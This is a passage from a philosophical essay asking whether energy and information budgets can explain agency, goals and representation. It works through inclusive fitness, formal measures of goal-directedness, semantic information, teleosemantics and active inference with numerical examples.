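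*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a weaker definition, under which "any goals are valid for any agent". The definition covers designed machines and people with unusual aims. It also removes any link between an agent's goal and its energy supply, so a resource account would need a separate argument for that link.

The designer's choice explains how a machine got its goal, but not why the designer has goals of their own. Someone who builds an engine for 0s may want to power a pump, win a prize or test a theory, and the engine's energy balance could be the same in all three cases.

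### Selection and acts that lose energy

Natural selection can explain why organisms have goals without assuming a designer. Suppose Ushveridze's engines can build copies of themselves, and each copy takes 37 kT of energy. A matched engine extracts this much from about 100 cells. If it and its descendants copy themselves whenever they have enough energy, there will be about a thousand engines after each has read 1,000 cells, provided there is enough tape. The mirror-image engine runs down and leaves no copies. Selection therefore explains why most engines in a later population are matched to their tape.

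Selection doesn't favour the design with the largest energy surplus. A matched engine that never copies itself will have about 370 kT in reserve after 1,000 cells, while engines that keep copying themselves will have almost nothing. Yet the engine that doesn't copy itself is soon a tiny minority. An engine needs energy to copy itself, but the number of copies determines which design spreads.

Real organisms make similar trade-offs. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they return to fresh water, use up their reserves swimming upstream and spawning, and then die. A salmon that stayed at sea and kept eating might have a better energy balance but no young. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears away part of her body.

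Biologists explain such behaviour by inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives as well as on its own. In a simple form of the theory, selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings, r is usually a half. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more satisfies the condition, because 1.5 is greater than 1. If it gave the same help to a stranger, r would be about zero and the condition would fail. The helper uses the same energy in both cases, so the energy cost cannot explain why selection favours one and not the other.

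A defender might enlarge the system to include the relatives. This works fairly well for honeybees, because a colony shares a store of honey and a worker that dies defending it may improve the colony's energy balance. It works less well for salmon, which die before their young begin to feed and share no store with them. Some of a salmon's energy goes into eggs and some to the bears and gulls that eat its body. We can count the eggs as a gain and the bear's meal as a loss only if we have already decided to track the salmon's descendants. Inclusive fitness includes that choice, but it measures offspring weighted by relatedness. Energy is then still a constraint, but no longer the quantity to maximise.

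Inclusive fitness also leaves open what the animal wants. An animal's drive can differ from what selection favours, as with the crow's appetite for large whelks. A salmon can swim upstream without representing its future grandchildren.

Fasting on principle is harder to explain in terms of either energy or inclusive fitness. Ushveridze can account for a short fast, because his total covers a whole path and allows temporary losses. But a hunger strike may end in death, so its losses may not be temporary. Suppose two people go on hunger strike, one to demand a new law and the other to stop it. They could lose the same weight at the same rate, so their energy records would match although their goals are opposite. If they also had similar families, inclusive fitness wouldn't distinguish them either. Selection may explain why people care about justice or reputation, but not which side a striker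 takes.

Barandiaran and colleagues can include such cases because they allow norms to arise in psychological and cultural forms of life that sustain themselves, without a direct link to biological survival. On this view, a striker may be maintaining a commitment, or an identity as someone who keeps it, even though this harms the body. This plausibly describes some hunger strikers. But if an observer may decide after the fact which identity a person was maintaining, the theory can fit almost any behaviour. Foraging models have the same problem when someone chooses the currency after seeing the behaviour. To make a prediction, the observer would need independent evidence of the commitment before the fast began.

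### Tests for having a goal

Most formal tests for goals build on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a test that compares two descriptions of a system. The system is either a device that follows rules linking its situation to its next move, or an agent that usually takes the best available step towards some goal. An observer first gives the two descriptions equal odds, then updates those odds using Bayes' rule as the system moves.

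This was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description predicts the triangle's next move from what is in front of it and the direction of its last move. In the agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives each description's surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed moves. A lower number means a better prediction.

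| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns from one balloon to another, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents cannot switch goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

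A difference of seven, as in the second row, means that one description is about a thousand times more probable than the other. The method can also identify an agent despite some incompetence, since the triangle still counts as one after taking nearly twice as many steps as necessary.

The fourth and fifth rows have the same path, but the result changes with the observer's assumption about whether agents can change their minds. The result also depends on the list of goals. A guard on patrol might also walk in circles, but "patrol the area" is not one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective, and assume the observer already knows where the system ends and its environment begins.

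*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how strongly behaviour is directed at a particular goal. It uses model decision-makers with every level of competence at maximising a given utility function, each behaving as randomly as that level allows. The score is how much better the best-fitting model predicts the behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or right, and the two are equally likely. The mouse scores 0.19 nats if it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, 0.69 if it always does, and zero if it moves at random.

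A mouse that went the right way 88 per cent of the time would score 0.33 nats, the same as the cost in the example from Ortega and Braun. The two match in this simple case because both measure how far the choices are from even odds. The score also has the same limitation as the cost. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80 per cent of the time, because reversing the utility function doesn't change the result. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the score a minus sign when a system does worse than chance. The sign identifies the direction, but only relative to a utility function someone has already proposed.

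If nobody knows the goal, the method can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. The observer still has to choose which variables the function can depend on. If these include the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because the function can reward whatever the system does.

One of their theorems bears on whether a crow wants energy or open shells. If a decision affects a later variable only through an earlier one, the decision scores at least as high for the earlier variable as for the later one. Dropping a whelk affects the energy the crow gets from it only by opening the shell, so the drop scores at least as high for opening the shell as for obtaining that energy. The scores therefore cannot be used to show that opening the shell is merely a means. The theorem no longer applies if the energy used in flying is included, because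 flying affects the crow's reserves directly.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from those that happen to fit the behaviour. For example, an experimenter could alter only the energy in a crow's whelks and compare how well "maximise energy" and "open large shells" predict the bird's later choices. This would test an energy surplus as one hypothesis among several, but it would not derive a goal from physics.

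Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. Since nothing it does can get it cheese, it scores zero for wanting cheese, however thoroughly it searches. They also point out that a mouse heading for cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and that these possibilities can be refined with no obvious end. Adding a second mouse soon makes the calculation impractical, because each animal's best move may depend on what the other is likely to do.

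These examples show that a low score is weak evidence that a goal is absent, which MacDermott and colleagues also accept. The claim that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively goes further. The score doesn't determine which variables to use, but two observers who agree on the variables, the possible utility functions and the environment will calculate the same score. Experiments can also help distinguish between some similar goals. For example, a mouse that ignores cheese after a large meal of something else probably wanted relief from hunger rather than cheese in particular.

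All of these tests rely on behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues think that evidence from a system's organisation is stronger, and MacDermott and colleagues see possible advantages in examining the inside of a neural network, though they consider the methods immature. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one attempt, in which researchers trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity. The researchers first had to decide which training examples were goal-directed, so the classifier depended on their judgement about what having a goal means.

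## The objection that representation is left out

When a mouse searches a maze for cheese that isn't there, the obvious explanation is that something in its brain represents cheese. Critics of physical-resource accounts argue that amounts of energy and information can't explain this, because correlation and stored order are found throughout the physical world, but only some physical states are about something and can be wrong about it.

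The width of a tree's rings correlates with past rainfall. If insects stunt a tree in a wet year, a forester who sees the narrow ring may wrongly infer a drought. Only the forester is mistaken, because the tree does not use its rings to guide what it does.

### Does an engine's setting represent its tape?

Ushveridze's one-atom engine is a better candidate for representation than a tree ring. The engine wastes work unless its setting Q equals R, the actual frequency of atoms on the left. The setting therefore has a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

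This standard applies to the tape as a whole. A setting is wrong if another setting would have yielded more energy over the whole tape. An engine set at 0.9 loses 1.61 kT each time it meets an atom on the right, but its setting is exactly right if that happens once in ten cells. On the same tape, an engine set at 0.99 gains an average of 0.22 kT per cell, but its setting is wrong because 0.9 would have yielded more.

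One objection is that the setting doesn't determine which outside cause it is about. Nine atoms in ten might be on the left because a worker loaded the tape that way or because another machine sorted it. The engine would behave identically in both cases, and nothing in it makes the setting about the worker, the machine or the atoms. By contrast, the crow's estimate is about the whelk, even though only light from it reaches the crow's eye. A defender can answer that the setting is about only the atoms at the piston. This is reasonable, but it means the engine can't represent anything it isn't touching.

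The setting also can't stand for something absent. If someone puts the engine on a shelf, Q is still 0.9, but there is no tape for that value to fit or fail to fit. The Autonomous Turing Machine does slightly better, because it keeps the pattern "black, right, black" while it is reading white pixels. But it uses that pattern only when it reaches a black pixel, and can't use it to look for a line the way the mouse looks for cheese.

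### Information that matters for survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to separate meaningful correlations from the rest. They define semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing. To measure it, a researcher scrambles the system's correlations with its surroundings and checks whether the system survives.

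1. The researcher divides the world into a system and its surroundings, and chooses a period to study and the probabilities of the starting states.
2. The researcher chooses a viability measure, a number for how well the system still exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use minus the entropy of the system's state.
3. The researcher calculates the viability the system reaches when nobody interferes.
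4. The researcher then pairs the system's starting states with surroundings at random and runs the same dynamics again. The drop in viability is the value of the information.
5. Finally, the researcher scrambles only part of the information, by merging some states of the surroundings so that the system can't tell them apart. Among the versions that leave viability unchanged, the one that keeps the least information gives the amount of semantic information.

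The last step is necessary because a full scramble doesn't show which correlations mattered. A system might have one bit of information about which of two places holds its food, and 1,000 other bits that make no difference to its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits would harm the system, but so would scrambling only the bit about food.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean are in much the same state an hour later. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if moved to random places in the forest. The hurricane is the important case for a physical-resource account because it is highly ordered and uses a great deal of free energy, yet its correlations with its surroundings contribute little to its survival.

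In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle place knowing exactly where the food is. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent can eat food within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places. Merging them leaves 1.37 bits, and merging any more would reduce the agent's viability. About 60 per cent of its information is therefore semantic.

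The test also gives a different reason why information matters to an energy budget. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger with a million joules of free energy in one of two places, and an agent with time to visit only one. Finding out which place it is in takes at least kT ln 2 of work. An agent that doesn't know misses the hamburger half the time, losing 500,000 joules on average. At room temperature, this is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ times the minimum work needed to acquire the bit. In Ushveridze's engine, a bit yields at most kT ln 2 because the engine uses it as fuel. A bit that leads to food can bring in far more energy, so a defender of the physical-resource account can explain why animals seek information without claiming that it is a significant fuel.

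Semantic information also has a direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. A bacterium's information about a nutrient solution helps the bacterium survive, but the solution doesn't depend on information about the bacterium. This answers the objection that a whelk carries as much information about a crow's estimate as the estimate carries about the whelk.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

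*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to a simulated forager. The forager moves in a straight line at constant speed across a square containing about 1,000 items of food, each of which refills a tenth of the forager's tank. It detects items up to four units away and collects any within one unit. When it detects an item, it turns towards it and keeps going until it collects something. It dies when its tank is empty.

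The researchers chose expected lifetime as the viability measure. They scrambled the forager's information by adding a random error to the direction it took when it detected food. With no error it headed straight for the food, and with the largest error it went in a completely random direction. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of noise.

The forager still reaches an item at the edge of its range if its heading is off by up to 14.5 degrees, because it passes within one unit of the item. Staying within this limit takes about 3.6 bits of information per detection. More accurate foragers took slightly shorter routes but lived hardly any longer, while less accurate ones sometimes missed their food and died sooner. With little noise, the simulations lasted about 750 time steps on average, 15 times as long as a full tank lasts without food. By the paper's formula, a forager that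 sets off in random directions lasts only 0.83 times as long as a full tank would. It starts with half a tank, so the rest comes from food it finds by luck.

The threshold of 3.6 bits depends only on the ratio between the forager's collecting distance and its sensor's range. Its speed and rate of fuel use affect how long it lives, but not how accurately it has to aim. If its sensor reached twice as far, it would need about 4.6 bits. The threshold was also the same when the forager wandered at random between detections. So although the forager lives on energy, its energy balance alone isn't enough to work out how much information it needs.

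The simulation measures how much information matters, but not what that information is about. When the forager misses an item, its internal marker for "target found" stays on, and the forager continues in a straight line until it happens to collect something else. The marker looks like a false representation. But it could stand for either the missed item or food somewhere ahead, and in the second case it might still be true. The 3.6-bit measurement doesn't determine which of these the marker represents.

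### Who decides what counts as surviving?

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as "endogenously defined", unlike a goal imposed from outside. *The Physics of Life* (2025) likewise treats viability, such as an agent's ability to avoid a state resembling death, as emerging from the interaction between the agent and its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously write that the scientist analysing the system determines the viability measure. Their wording fits the simulation better because, although the forager's dynamics determine how long it lives, the researchers decided that living longer mattered.

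Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that choosing a viability measure is still less arbitrary than choosing a goal, because the measure has to apply to any physical system and a system usually has to keep existing to achieve anything else. The second reason holds for most goals, but not for that of a salmon that swims upstream to spawn and then dies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also hope that researchers could eventually derive the measure from a system's own dynamics.

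Minus entropy is also an imperfect measure of survival. A system with high entropy is very unlikely to be alive, because only a tiny proportion of the possible arrangements of an organism's atoms are living ones. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that for a bacterium the proportion is about one in 2^46,000,000. But low entropy doesn't guarantee life, since freezing a crow lowers its entropy and kills it. The probability that the system is in a living state is a more direct measure, but the researcher has to specify which states are living to use it.

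Djordjevic proposes that any measure of intelligence based on energy should include a usefulness filter, which counts only information that bears on a chosen standard of survival or success. He, too, leaves that standard open. His preprint illustrates the filter with a toy task in which a machine observes two independent random bits. The first bit determines which action keeps the machine viable, and the second is irrelevant. Three machines each train on eight examples. One learns the rule and stores only the first bit, one memorises every combination in a lookup table, and one stores only the irrelevant bit.

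| Machine | Bits stored | Useful bits | Assumed minimum cost, in kT ln 2 | Accuracy in training | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 50% | 0.00 |

Adaptive reach is the average chance of staying viable in new environments, which here contain between one and four irrelevant bits. The energy figures come from assuming that the lookup table erases three bits per example and the other machines erase two. The rule learner and the noise memoriser store the same amount and use the same energy, so the filter, rather than either total, shows which of them has learned anything relevant.

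But the filter doesn't distinguish the rule learner from the lookup table. Both have one useful bit although their adaptive reach is very different, so Djordjevic measures adaptive reach separately. The number of useful bits also depends on which bit he declared relevant. If survival depended on the second bit instead, the noise memoriser would have one useful bit and the rule learner would have none, although nothing inside either machine would have changed.

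### Relevance and error

Information can be relevant without being accurate. Suppose a fourth machine stores the opposite of Djordjevic's first bit but acts as if it had stored the bit itself. It always chooses the wrong action. Yet its stored bit correlates perfectly with the first bit, so it has one useful bit, as the rule learner does.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say their theory does allow for misrepresentation, because information can have negative value. They imagine a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. If someone scrambled its information, it would swim in random directions and survive longer. But this bacterium seems to have accurate information about where the food is but to use it badly, so it isn't clear that it misrepresents anything.

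The value of information is also an average over many cases, whereas a crow can misjudge a single whelk. Another of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measures suits single cases better. It compares how often two states occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a bird hides its food in one of two equally likely trees and remembers the right one nine times in ten. When its memory matches the tree, the measure is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. When it doesn't, the measure is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The same ratios appear in the work formula for an engine set at 0.9.

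The negative figure picks out the bird's mistakes, but it treats the memory as a state that goes with one tree 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. If the food is in the less likely tree, the pairing is unusual, but the memory isn't strictly false, because it goes with that tree 10 per cent of the time. To say that the bird was wrong, we have to assume that its memory was meant to indicate the likelier tree.

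The test can also miss things that an animal represents. Suppose the bird remembers two equally good stores and has time to visit only one. A researcher could scramble its memory of either one without affecting its survival, so either memory could equally well be counted as the semantic one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat this as redundancy, though it seems more natural to say that the bird remembers both. They don't claim to have a theory of representation, and they say their framework sidesteps the question of which internal representations a system uses, if any.

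### Content from evolutionary history

Teleosemantics is a philosophical approach that uses evolved function to explain what an internal state is meant to indicate. As Kolchinsky and Wolpert summarise it, a trait carries information about something if natural selection favoured the trait because it correlated with that thing in the past. For example, a frog flicks out its tongue when it sees a small black spot. Selection favoured this response because such spots were often flies and eating flies helped frogs to reproduce, so on this view the spot means "fly".

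The teleosemantic view clearly explains single mistakes. If a frog snaps at a small black pellet, its state still means "fly", because the response evolved to catch flies, so the frog is wrong. The view also gives a different result from the scrambling test. Suppose a keeper feeds a frog by hand and rolls harmless pellets past it. Scrambling what the frog sees wouldn't affect its survival, so by that test what it sees contains no semantic information. On the teleosemantic view, the frog's response to each pellet is still about flies, and still wrong.

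Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that this approach applies only to systems that have undergone natural selection, which excludes organisms designed in a laboratory. They also want a theory based on what a system does now, regardless of its origin. A system's history may also not determine the content precisely. Flies, food and small dark moving things usually occurred together in the frog's past, so selection could have favoured snapping for its connection with any of them. If the content is "small dark moving thing", a frog that snaps at a rolling pellet has made no mistake.

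If teleosemantics is right, some of Ushveridze's engines could have representations. Suppose engines copied themselves, and those set at 0.9 spread because their tapes had nine atoms in ten on the left. The function of the setting would then be to match that frequency. A descendant on a random tape would be in error and would lose 0.51 kT per cell. An identical engine that formed by chance would lose the same amount on that tape without being in error, because its setting has no function. So on this theory, a system's current energy balance can't determine what its states represent.

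### One machine, many interpretations

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) examine what a machine's workings alone can establish about its beliefs. They use an interpretation map, which assigns each of the machine's physical states a belief about the outside world, expressed as a set of probabilities. The interpretation is consistent if each new input moves the machine to a state whose assigned belief is the one Bayes' rule requires.

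This rules out some interpretations. If a finite machine could move from any state to any other under every input, the only consistent interpretations would assign the same belief to every state. But a machine that passes the test can have several quite different interpretations, and Virgo and colleagues point out that we can't tell from its internal dynamics which is correct.

One of their examples is a counter that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation, such as heads and tails. Suppose it has recorded three more heads than tails. On one interpretation, the machine is deciding whether the coin lands heads 60 or 40 per cent of the time. If both were equally likely at the start, it is now 77 per cent confident that the figure is 60. On another, the possibilities are 90 and 10 per cent, and from the same even start the machine is now 99.9 per cent confident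 that the figure is 90. Both interpretations obey Bayes' rule at every step. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the first interpretation gives the machine a sensible belief, while the second makes it almost certain of something false. Whether the machine is mistaken therefore depends on the interpretation.

Energy can narrow the choice of interpretation. Suppose the counter controls a one-atom engine whose tape has an atom on the left for every head. When the count is three, the setting with the best expected yield is 0.55 under the first interpretation and 0.90 under the second. If the counter moves the setting to 0.90, the second interpretation fits better. This is an advantage of a physical-resource account, because the work at stake gives evidence of how strong a belief is.

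Inferring the engine's belief from its setting requires an assumption about its goal. Suppose nine atoms in ten are on the left and the engine has 2 kT in reserve. If its setting is 0.9 and the first atom is on the right, the piston needs 2.2 kT to compress that atom, so the engine stops. At 0.8 the piston needs only 1.4 kT, so the engine keeps going. The lower setting yields slightly less energy on average but makes the engine less likely to stop early. An observer who sees a setting of 0.8 can't tell whether the engine believes the frequency is 80 per cent, or believes it is 90 per cent and is guarding against that risk. Nor does the setting show whether the belief is about the atoms or about whatever arranged them.

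Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend interpretations to goals and actions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which part of the world's state is hidden. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation under which its actions are the best ones given its beliefs. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) makes explicit that the observer, not the system, chooses the interpretation.

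It doesn't follow that every interpretation is equally good. Virgo and colleagues leave open that wider context could determine the right one, for instance if a designer intended it or evolution selected for it. This would combine their approach with teleosemantics, since the machine's dynamics would limit the possible contents and its history would help determine which of them it has.

### Agency without representation

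Enactivists, who explain minds through living bodies and their interactions with the world, reply that basic agency doesn't need representation. According to both *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) and Barandiaran and colleagues' account of self-maintenance, a bacterium's needs determine what is good or bad for it. Food therefore matters to it whether or not anything inside it represents food.

*The Problem of Meaning* also points out that researchers can model a swinging pendulum, or the Watt governor that regulates a steam engine's speed, as inferring the hidden causes of what it observes. It treats such models as descriptions only, so a model can be accurate without showing that the system represents anything.

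The thesis *Tools for Thought* (van Es, 2021) applies a similar argument to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs. In a chapter with Erik Myin, van Es describes a system that meets all four conditions that the theory's supporters use for representation, but intuitively doesn't represent anything. He also argues that an organism doesn't need representation to deal with absent things, because the mechanisms that explain how it deals with things in front of it can explain this too.

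The reply is persuasive for bacteria. If a chemical mechanism explains how a bacterium reaches food, saying that the bacterium also represents the food may explain nothing more. This weakens the objection, because a physical-resource account could leave out representation and still cover basic agency. But the reply doesn't show that energy is enough, since enactivists think that what matters to an organism depends on how it maintains itself and on its history.

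The bird that hid food is a harder case. An enactivist can say that hiding the food changed the bird so that it now flies to a particular tree, and that nothing in the bird needs to stand for the food. That explanation would be enough if the bird only repeated the same route. But suppose it could also reach the tree from a new direction, and stopped going there after seeing another bird take the food. The same memory would lead to different actions in different circumstances, and it is hard to explain why those actions were appropriate without saying that the memory was about the food in that tree.

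## Active inference and the free-energy principle

According to active inference, an animal has a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. It uses this model both to form beliefs about hidden things, such as the location of food, and to decide what to do. The free-energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is the broader claim that any system that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were doing this. The term "free energy" comes from physics, but in both theories the quantity minimised is a measure of error.

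### What variational free energy measures

Suppose a lizard can be in sun or shade and can feel warm or cold. In its model, the probability of being in the sun is 90 per cent, and the probability of feeling warm is 95 per cent in the sun and 10 per cent in the shade. The probability of feeling cold is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.135, and the surprisal of feeling cold is −ln 0.135, or 2.00 nats.

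This calculation adds up the probabilities of every possible cause of the cold. That is easy with two causes, but usually impossible with the enormous number of causes in a realistic model. Variational free energy avoids the problem. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives it as

variational free energy = D(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − ln p(o),

where o is the observation, s is the hidden state, q(s) is the animal's current belief about that state and p(s|o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The last term is the surprisal. The Kullback-Leibler divergence in front of it is never negative, so variational free energy is never below surprisal. The two are equal only when the current belief is the one Bayes' rule requires.

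The formula can be evaluated without knowing the correct answer in advance, although it seems to require it. Gottwald and Braun (2020) show in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* that the two terms combine into the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s). This requires only the current belief, q(s), and the probability that the model gives to each state together with the observation, p(o,s).

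If the lizard feels cold but still believes there is a 90 per cent chance that it is in the sun, its variational free energy is 2.71. Bayes' rule gives a 67 per cent chance of shade, and adopting that belief lowers the figure to 2.00, which is the surprisal of feeling cold. Becoming certain of shade would raise it to 2.41. Perception cannot reduce variational free energy below the surprisal, so to reduce it further the lizard has to change what it feels. If it crawls into the sun, feels warm and updates its belief, the figure falls to 0.15. It falls only because the model makes warmth probable, which is how the theory introduces goals.

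Gottwald and Braun trace the name "free energy" to Hermann von Helmholtz, who introduced a thermodynamic free energy and also argued that perception relies on internal models, but never connected the two. Dayan, Hinton and colleagues made the connection in 1995 with the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns by minimising variational free energy. Both free energies are an average "energy" minus an entropy term. In the variational case, the energy is −ln p(o,s), the negative logarithm of a probability, so variational free energy is measured in nats instead of joules.

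The "two kinds" of free energy in Gottwald and Braun's title are variational free energy and the trade-off between performance and deliberation that Ortega and Braun studied, not variational and thermodynamic free energy. Gottwald and Braun also point out that the same belief minimises many other measures of error. Saying that a brain minimises variational free energy is therefore a bit like saying that a line fitted to data minimises the squared error. The biological content has to come from elsewhere, and in active inference it comes from homeostasis, the way organisms keep variables such as blood sugar within a range.

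### Surprisal and the engine's work

Ushveridze's one-atom engine links surprisal to physical work. On a tape where a fraction R of the atoms are on the left, an engine with setting Q has an average surprisal of −R ln Q − (1 − R) ln(1 − Q). Replacing Q with P gives the average surprisal under the odds set by the cell's physical division. The work formula is the difference between the two:

average work = kT × (average surprisal under P − average surprisal under Q).

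If nine atoms in ten are on the left and the cells are divided in half, these averages are 0.69 and 0.33 for the matched engine, so it yields 0.37 kT. At a setting of 0.99, the engine's surprisal rises to 0.47 and the work falls to 0.22 kT. With the tape and cells unchanged, each one-nat reduction in the engine's surprisal yields exactly kT of extra work. The engine has no hidden states to infer, so its variational free energy equals its surprisal. On a fixed tape, the setting that minimises variational free energy therefore also maximises work.

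They can lead to different choices if the engine can also choose its tape. The table assumes that the engine adjusts its setting to match each tape.

| Tape | Atoms on the left (R) | Left compartment's share (P) | Average surprisal, in nats | Work per cell, in kT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Mostly right | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Left compartment fills most of the cell | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |

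To minimise surprisal, the engine should choose the last tape. It would get no work from that tape because the atoms are already in equilibrium, which surprisal doesn't measure.

The other two tapes are equally useful to an engine that can adjust its setting. An animal whose model always gives "left" a probability of 0.9 would have an average surprisal of 0.33 on the first and 2.08 on the second. An animal with a fixed model therefore has to seek the input it expects, while one that can change its model can adapt to any regular input.

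The engine's work also depends on temperature, whereas its surprisal does not. Its errors directly slow the piston. In a computer simulation of active inference, by contrast, a rise in variational free energy changes numbers in memory but doesn't drain the power supply. A real lizard suffers from the cold because cold slows its chemistry, whatever probability the lizard gives to being warm.

### The dark-room problem

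If animals minimise surprisal, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often different sensations occur, the theory predicts that animals will shut out sensation. If it depends on how an animal interprets its sensations, almost any behaviour can reduce surprise under the right interpretation, and the theory seems true by definition.

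Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 90 per cent, which matches how often the animal sees light outdoors. A dark room is perfectly predictable, so its sensory entropy is zero, compared with 0.33 nats outdoors. But the animal's surprisal is 2.30 nats at every moment in the room and averages 0.33 nats outdoors, so it should leave. Cave-dwelling animals have different models and stay in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore calls the problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

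This answers the original puzzle only if the model doesn't adapt to the room. Suppose the animal estimates the probability of light from experience, and starts as if it had seen light nine times and darkness once. After 90 more observations of darkness, it gives darkness a probability of 91 per cent, and the surprisal of staying has fallen to 0.09, so the animal no longer has much reason to leave. Friston's reply therefore depends on some expectations that experience cannot easily revise. Natural selection could plausibly have fixed expectations about temperature or blood sugar, but it is less obvious where a fixed expectation of novelty or play would come from.

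*The Problems with Prediction* separates this puzzle from two further worries, whether the theory can explain exploration and play and whether it can do so without becoming trivial. Andy Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, likewise worries that the theory fits too many ways of life. Friston accepts that there is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, in which organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. The comparison only partly helps, because biologists can also test claims about fitness. They can predict from the shape of a beak which birds will leave more young, and then count the young. A comparable test of active inference would have to establish an animal's expectations before using them to predict its behaviour.

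Calling these expectations "optimistic" doesn't provide that evidence. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an animal that sought out dark rooms would be just as optimistic in this sense, because it too would expect to be in its characteristic surroundings.

The equivalent of the dark room for Ushveridze's engine is an endless tape on which every cell holds a 0. In this ideal environment, the engine's surprisal is close to zero and it has nothing left to learn. Unlike an agent in a dark room, it must keep moving, because it uses up each cell it reads.

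The work formula has an advantage over surprisal alone because it explains why an engine should leave a predictable place with no fuel, and it needs no built-in expectation of anything better to do so. But it gives the engine no reason to leave the corridor. A physical-resource account easily explains why a tapeworm stays in a well-fed host, where it has steady food and little variety, but less easily explains why a well-fed crow plays.

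### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation the animal has already made. To choose between plans, active inference uses expected free energy, which scores each plan by the observations it is likely to lead to. The formula in Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, amounts to

G = average of −ln C(o) − expected information gain.

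C(o) is the probability of observation o under the agent's preferences, so the first term is small when the plan is likely to lead to preferred observations. Expected information gain is the average divergence between the agent's beliefs about hidden states after and before the observation. A lower G is better, and in the simplest version the agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G).

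For example, a bird might prefer food, with C = 0.9 for finding food and 0.1 for finding none. It can stay at its roost, where there is no food, visit a familiar beach that has food on a random half of days, or visit a new beach that is equally likely to always have food or never have it.

| Plan | Average of −ln C(o) | Information gain | G | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the roost | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 10% |
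| Familiar beach | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 30% |
| New beach | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 60% |

The two beaches offer the same chance of food today, but visiting the new one also reveals what kind of beach it is. If the two probabilities were reversed, so that the bird preferred to find no food, it would choose the roost 50 per cent of the time, the familiar beach 17 per cent and the new one 33 per cent.

Goals therefore enter through C, which can represent almost any goal. If each observation has a utility U, setting C proportional to exp(U) gives matching preferences. C could represent a hunger striker's preference for going without food. It could also represent a preference for a large energy surplus, which would make Ushveridze's account a special case, but the formula doesn't favour that preference over any other. Much like Ortega and Braun's theory of decisions, active inference leaves a place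 for goals without specifying them.

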